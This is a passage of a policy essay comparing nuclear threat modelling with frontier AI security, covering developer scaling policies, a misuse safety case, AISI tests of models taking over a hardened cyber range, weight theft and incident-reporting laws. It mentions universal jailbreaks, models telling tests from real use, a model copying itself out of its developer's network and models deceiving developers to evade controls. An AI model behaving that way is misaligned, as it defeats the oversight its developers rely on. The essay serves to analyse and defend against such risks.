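The nuclear threat and RAND's third class both include an insider, and RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed many insiders from the scope of its security standard for ASL-3, a level on its own scale rather than RAND's. It had not yet applied ASL-3 to any model. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

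Eight days later Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 to a new model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. The objection is strong, because a company should find any reasons to relax a requirement well before it comes into force. There may be good reasons to exclude an engineer with broad access from the attackers that safeguards must withstand, since stopping one is expensive and slows everybody else down.

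The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists for each dangerous capability both what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. At some thresholds the two differ widely.

One threshold is reached when a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which probably means security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

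For a model that can automate AI research, the industry column again points to about SL4 and adds protection against malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. The company column lists ambitious security research projects, logging of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour and a published risk report with outside review. The task force's draft calls for SL5 at about the same point. Anthropic leaves some room for this because it would set the requirement by the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible safety regime, so a rival that had joined one would no longer count as a threat. No reactor rule makes the size of the attacking force depend on a treaty, but the idea is sensible where the likely thieves include other developers and their governments.

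OpenAI bases its threshold on what the model can do rather than on who might attack it. It places a model at its "Critical" level for cyber risk if, without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards. This kind of threshold determines when stronger protection is due, but not whether that protection must stop a student or an intelligence agency.

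Signatories to the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and the goal must take account of the models' current and likely future capabilities. The Security Goal is very close to a design basis threat, except that each developer writes its own. The Code does not specify how capable the insiders are, so two companies could both comply while preparing for insiders with very different capabilities.

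### Testing against a chosen attacker

Once a developer has specified an attacker, it can measure its safeguards against that attacker. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a refusal rate doesn't account for repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an account that keeps trying may face stricter limits, so the useful measure is the total effort an attacker needs to get through.

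*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate risk from the effort an attacker needs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that the help its AI assistant gives novices adds less than a set amount, T, of expected harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm.

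1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, people whom the developer pays to break the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long each answer takes. Its members must be at least as capable as the novices, must have the same resources and may not own shares in the company.
3. A separate team estimates how much time a banned user would lose in getting a new account, and the developer adds this to the total.
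4. The developer combines the delay with estimates of how long novices persist and how often they succeed.
5. It compares the resulting risk with T.

The fourth step uses a short formula. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how the lengths of attempts are distributed. Safeguards leave f(t) alone and stretch p(t), so that the same progress takes longer. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

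A simplified example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and a novice using an unprotected model has a 10 percent chance of success after 30 days of work and none before that. If 40 percent of novices keep going for 30 days, there are 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 successes a year. If getting round the safeguards takes another 60 days, and only 5 percent of novices last for 90, there are 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 successes a year. If novices without any AI would succeed 0.02 times a year, the unprotected model adds 0.78 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.08. But if 15 percent would last for 90 days, the protected model adds 0.28. The red team can measure the delay fairly well, but the share of novices who would persist is an expert's guess about people nobody has interviewed.

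Clymer and colleagues also consider what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail because someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer anything. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices still need time to do the work. The developer has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, leaving two months to spare. The researchers call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the one-month deadline is an arbitrary choice. They also do not claim that the approach works for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

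Like the analysis of a large pipe break, the procedure uses a fixed scenario, pessimistic assumptions and a limit to compare with the result. However, the NRC sets the limit on cladding temperature, whereas this developer chooses its own limit, T. The whole argument also depends on the claim that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices. A model that could help a well-funded team would need a second safety case with a different attacker, and delays would be much less likely to make a persistent, well-paid team give up.

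### What a cheap attacker can now do

These descriptions measure an attacker's skill by money, people and time. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published results that weaken the connection between those resources and skill. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

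Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the lower 95 percent bound on its success rate at about 78 percent. The typical run took longer than the five hours in the headline. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

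An amateur in the lowest class of RAND's table, with $1,000 and several days, could pay for five of these $168 runs. The novice in the misuse safety case, with just under $30,000, could pay for more than 170.

The test conditions make the comparison less alarming. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help from the released versions. The network had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching for intruders, and one standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The set-up gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. However, Zorz notes that larger budgets, better software around the model or a human guiding it could improve the results.

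The missing defenders matter most because RAND's higher levels rely heavily on monitoring and people who respond to alarms, so the result does not show that an attacker with $168 could defeat SL3, let alone SL4. But it shows that one person who can get a capable model without safeguards can buy many hours of skilled, persistent work that until recently required a team.

That condition may not hold for long. AISI found earlier that models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by a gap that had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. The institute cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps. Those jumps are large. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a much easier simulated attack in only 3 of 10 attempts, according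 to AISI.

A developer that decided in 2024 which attackers its safeguards must withstand should therefore decide again. RAND warned that its ratings described current feasibility and that some could change substantially. The simplest revision is to assume that every class of attacker has a strong AI model and reassess which of the 38 routes each could use. This will not always show greater risk, because defenders have the same models and can use them to find flaws first. But a company that knows of the December result and keeps its old ratings would repeat TEPCO's error with the tsunami estimates.

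### Setting the line by need or by feasibility

Anthropic adopted its two columns to address a collective-action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build better protection while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. It now says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

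The argument works better for pausing development than for preventing theft. If several companies hold equally capable models, a thief will go to the least protected, and extra security at one of the others achieves little. But a company well ahead of its rivals has something a thief can get nowhere else, so the outcome depends on its own security. Anthropic accepts much of this. It promises that if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. The weakness of the promise is that this evidence is hard to get. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is the only company with such a model.

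Every other developer can make the same argument. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly and kept its protections stronger than the competitor's. If each company waits for the others, their safeguards may all stay at a level that none of them considers adequate.

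Still, a company that cannot meet a requirement is likely to qualify it in a new footnote, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. Publishing the adequate level beside the planned one at least lets outsiders measure the gap. Anthropic must also state in its risk reports whether it believes it meets the industry standard. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with competitors, its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

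Reactor owners do not face this problem in the same form, because the NRC requires all of them to defend against the same threat and no utility loses customers to a rival with fewer guards. The police and the armed forces are responsible for attacks beyond the guards' capabilities. Anthropic would prefer a similar arrangement, in which outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. The auditors' 2006 findings suggest that such a body would need to write down the threat before asking companies what they can afford.

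## Preparing for AI scenarios outside the threat model

Every threat model leaves some events out. An organization may have foreseen an event and excluded it, as Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, or foreseen it and underestimated it, as TEPCO did with the tsunami. Sometimes nobody has thought of the event. Each kind of gap needs different preparation.

Nuclear regulators ask for a separate, less demanding analysis of events excluded from the design basis. The NRC left airliner crashes out of the design basis threat but had designers of new reactors work out what a crash would do. The IAEA takes the same approach to accidents outside the design basis, through its category of "design extension conditions". The AI counterpart is a written plan for attacks outside the threat model. A company that does not try to stop foreign intelligence services can still decide in advance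 whom to call and what to switch off if one gets in.

Planners need safety margins and updated estimates to guard against events they have underestimated. After Fukushima, the NRC required nuclear plant owners to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards. An AI developer can similarly add a margin to its estimate of a model's capabilities and decide in advance what will trigger a new estimate.

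Nobody can analyse an event that nobody has imagined, so preparation for one has to work whatever the cause. Reactors have symptom-based procedures and portable pumps for this purpose. For AI, the nearest structural equivalents are monitoring for unusual activity, a quick way to cut off access, and a duty to report near misses.

The loss of a model's weights can fall into any of these groups. A company that planned only for criminals had excluded theft by a foreign state, while one that expected the state to use 100 specialists and faced 1,000 had underestimated it. If the model copied itself out through a maintenance channel that nobody had considered, the event was unimagined. Once the weights are gone, all these companies have the same few options.

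### What a developer can still do after a theft

A developer has many more options in a milder case, where users find a new way to misuse a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

| Action | New misuse route in a hosted model | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Usage records may reveal it | Network alarms may reveal the copying, but the developer cannot watch the copy in use |
| Revoke | The developer can ban accounts and block the method | The developer can shut the thief out of its network but cannot disable the copy |
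| Roll back | The developer can restore an earlier model or withdraw this one | Changes to the developer's version do not affect the thief's |
| Report | The developer can warn authorities, rivals and likely victims | The same, though nobody may know where the copy is |

Someone who steals a copy of the model can retrain it so that it no longer refuses anything. Running the copy still takes powerful computers, and it does not improve when the developer releases a better model, so its commercial value falls, though it may remain just as useful for a particular attack. In the misuse safety case of Clymer and colleagues, the developer had a month to fix a universal jailbreak or restrict access, but neither remedy works on a stolen copy.

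The remaining measures resemble emergency planning around a reactor. The developer can tell software makers which flaws the model can find, so the makers can fix them first, and can warn health authorities if the model could help someone make a pathogen. A developer that deliberately publishes its model's weights is in this position from the first day, although defenders then have the model too.

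### Layers that fail separately

Little works once the copy has left, so most of the protection has to act before then. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses nuclear reactors as a model for arranging that protection. It describes the five levels of nuclear defence in depth and three principles behind them: layers should be independent, differ in design and have backups.

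A 1961 accident illustrates the danger. A B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall and the aircraft's break-up defeated three of them, and a simple low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

For weight theft, the five levels might be a short list of people with access, alarms on unusual transfers, a cap on how fast data can leave, a way to cut the connection, and warnings to likely targets. One administrator's account may control the access list, the alarms and the cap, in which case a thief who takes over that account defeats all three, even though they look like separate layers.

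*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) suggests using traditional analysis of shared failures to judge how strong AI guardrails are. It also points out that a model able to speed up AI research could be a common cause of several other dangers, because it could help produce the cyber, biological and autonomous capabilities that developers track separately.

Ee and colleagues nevertheless advise against copying the nuclear scheme. Reactors follow a few well-understood designs, their accidents usually progress from a core melt to a release, and operators can shut them down into a safe state. AI systems fail in more ways and change faster. The researchers prefer methods from cybersecurity, starting with a "functional" approach that lists what an organisation must always be able to do, such as controlling access and monitoring its systems. These functions help against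 threats nobody has seen before, much as a symptom-based procedure does. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which functions matter most or how many threats they cover.

### Reporting near misses

A developer that discovers a gap in its threat model can warn others only if it recognises the event as worth reporting. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal duty to report such events, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biology.

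Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to the most extreme threats. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency. The agency could coordinate containment, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order every relevant developer to change its procedures.

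Nuclear practice supports reporting events that hurt nobody. In 2024 the owner of a Connecticut plant notified the NRC that the plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core was about to melt. Similarly, an AI developer that had claimed no criminal group could reach its weights would have to report an intruder who reached the server storing them, even if the intruder took nothing, because the break-in would weaken that claim.

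The agency's investigators would then ask whether the developer had failed to consider the threat or had considered it and failed to stop it. If the developer had not considered it, every developer would need to revise its threat model, whereas a failed safeguard might concern only that developer.

The proposal gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, including one that the list of threats is complete. This is the best part of the scheme, because any serious surprise would then be reportable by definition. He does not say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, or whether the duty would apply to models with published weights.

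Two state laws take a narrower approach, and their resemblance to nuclear reporting is only structural. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four things:

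- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

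California gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Both states require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A theft of weights that has not yet hurt anybody is therefore not a critical safety incident in either state. If a thief copies a model in March and somebody dies as a result in June, the developer has to report the theft only once it discovers the connection. The developer may never discover it, because it cannot see what the thief does with the copy.

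The condition about death or injury was added late to the California bill, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. An analysis for the California Legislature lists it among the amendments, describing it as narrowing some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The condition has some justification, since "unauthorised access" could otherwise include an employee opening the wrong folder. But the NRC handles minor events by allowing more time to report them, with deadlines from one hour to 24 according to severity, and a theft of weights is serious even if no one has been hurt. A warning would also be most useful then, before the theft leads to harm. Oddly, the deception category requires no injury, so both states treat deception by a model more strictly than a theft of weights when neither has injured anyone.

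Other developers will learn little from individual reports, which both states exempt from their public records laws. Each state will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. California may still expand its rules. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked in August 2026 for amendments that would "expand safeguards". In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

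McDermid and colleagues suggest another way to learn from near misses, which is to count each time a safeguard has to act. If several safeguards must fail before anyone is hurt, a developer can set a target for this count and track it over time without waiting for a disaster.

### Agreeing on responses beforehand

A report is of little use if nobody who receives it knows what to do. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers have concentrated on prevention and that each has planned its responses alone. For example, existing policies have no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself further, so companies and officials would have to discuss this case for the first time during the emergency.

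Mengesha borrows from nuclear safety, pandemic planning and the protection of critical infrastructure. The IAEA's standard classes of incident, for instance, let countries interpret an event quickly without first arguing about terms. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans. Each plan would list the triggers for action, the organisation's response and the resources it has set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and overlaps, and organisations might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

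For stolen weights, a developer's plan might say that if it confirms a large unexplained transfer, it will share the thief's methods with its rivals within six hours. A cloud company might promise to search for customers who have suddenly begun running a model of that size. Filed side by side, the two plans could reveal that the developer never intended to tell the cloud company. (The example is invented.)

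A registry can include only scenarios somebody has thought of, so it mainly helps with excluded and underestimated events. It would still give people practice working together, which should help with events not on the list. Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers because vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

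### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Engineers have measured how fast zirconium reacts with steam, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI systems fail. McDermid and colleagues knew of no proposal for an underlying safety science for the most advanced models. There is also no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate how often they happen.

The NRC, however, defines a design basis threat without estimating how often attacks will occur. It describes the attackers by judgment and tests the guards in mock assaults, and an AI developer can do much the same with RAND's classes of attackers and a red team. This answers the objection for theft and misuse, but less well for a model that misbehaves by itself, because no one can yet list what such a model might do the way the NRC can list weapons.

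Attackers, unlike earthquakes, also adapt. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, warn that against an opponent who searches for gaps, covering 99 percent of the possible routes can mean stopping only 1 percent of attacks. Nuclear security deals with the same problem by revising the assumed threat and repeating mock assaults.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A reactor's diesel generator that starts in a monthly test may still fail in a flood, but no reactor component can recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

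The best way to prepare is to rely on protections that work however the model behaves. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends "guards", simple outside systems that keep a complicated one within safe limits. A reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow. A cap on outgoing data is a good guard against the theft of model weights because data flow is just as easy to measure. There is no such simple measurement of whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous, so guards against misuse have to rely on harder judgments, often by another AI model.

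AI also develops faster than nuclear technology. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the NRC began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980. An AI rule that took five years would arrive several generations of models too late. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with safety arguments that expire. In its sketch, a developer includes a margin for a year of expected improvement from better software and prompting, and for additional training that uses over 10 percent of the computing power of the initial training. Once the model exceeds these margins, the developer must write a new safety case.

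This rule is sensible, but the margin is a forecast. AISI's results jumped so much between April and December 2026 that a one-year margin written in April would probably have been too small, as TEPCO's design tsunami was. Developers therefore need to check the margin against new results well before it is due to run out.

The most serious difference is the size and permanence of the harm. Ortega cites a 1975 estimate that the worst reactor accident would kill 3,000 people soon afterwards and up to 60,000 later from cancer. Collman and colleagues argue that harm from AI has no such known bound, since leading developers themselves discuss human extinction. Model weights also can't be recalled once they are stolen or publicly released.

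Published model weights, like released radioactive material, cannot be recalled. Nuclear regulators use practical elimination to require more prevention where emergency measures would fail. This suggests that a developer should determine whether a model could cause irreversible harm before publishing its weights, and should protect unpublished weights as though no later remedy existed. A developer who claims practical elimination would have to demonstrate it, which may be possible for a model too weak to do much damage. Nobody has done so for a system far more capable than people.

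### Borrowed terms and missing thresholds

Some safety engineers think AI developers have already borrowed too many terms. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call this "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Their main concern is military AI, but they also argue more broadly that a safety method can show a system is safe enough only after society has decided how much risk it will accept.

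Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of everyday risks, and a design target of 0.1. He thought that in a democracy engineers should measure the risk and others should decide how much was tolerable. The developer in the misuse safety case sets its own limit, T. Reactor regulation has not always kept the two jobs apart either, as auditors found in 2006 when they examined the NRC's design basis threat. But the NRC had to publish a proposal and answer comments on it, while an AI company can change its limit without doing either.

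Bloomfield and Rushby, who use the term "design basis", focus on the choice of hazards. They report that no modern aircraft accident was caused by a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were wrong, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that international commitments on AI safety do not explain how the dangers they cover were chosen. They also want developers to plan for recovery, not just prevention.

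The safety case is also borrowed from other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use it mainly to justify a release, by arguing that tests found nothing seriously wrong. In aerospace, engineers begin the argument at the design stage and continue it until the system is retired, and a test such as firing birds at an engine is one check among many. A safety case written only at the end risks becoming "paper safety", which just approves what the company already wants to do. A safety case about theft, for example, should cover who could copy the weights during training, months before release is considered.

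Collman and colleagues go further in an essay for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, which presents its essays as their authors' own views. They examined five companies' policies dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none stated how much risk would remain after the safeguards or how much was acceptable. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee, which implied that the risk from any others was small. Collman and colleagues argue that mature industries assume they have probably missed something important. They ask AI developers to estimate the chance that they have overlooked a dangerous capability, and to stop if the total risk exceeds the benefit.

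Developers have since revised some of these policies, and Anthropic's now provides for risk reports. The central criticism still holds, because a list of threats doesn't show how much risk comes from threats that are not on it. An estimate of that risk would at least open developers' assumptions about it to challenge. It could also create false confidence, as the Reactor Safety Study did by understating its uncertainties.

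Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases as a way to expose such assumptions without fixing rules too early. Some industries adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on fixed design rules, which gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules missed. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. It must also state a limit on risk, which in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a chance below 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

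A developer could not show from experience alone that a model meets that limit, because by the same arithmetic as for the guillotine break, it would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The safety case has to rest on an argument that the model cannot cause the harm or that the safeguards would stop it, and reviewers may miss a flaw in that argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, and that critics say such cases give false assurance.

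Flexibility is still the better choice while the technology changes this quickly, provided that someone other than the developer can also decide when to revise the case. Ortega's reporting rule would help by requiring the developer to tell the agency about any break-in that weakened a claim about security, even if nothing was stolen. The agency could then order the developer to revise the case.
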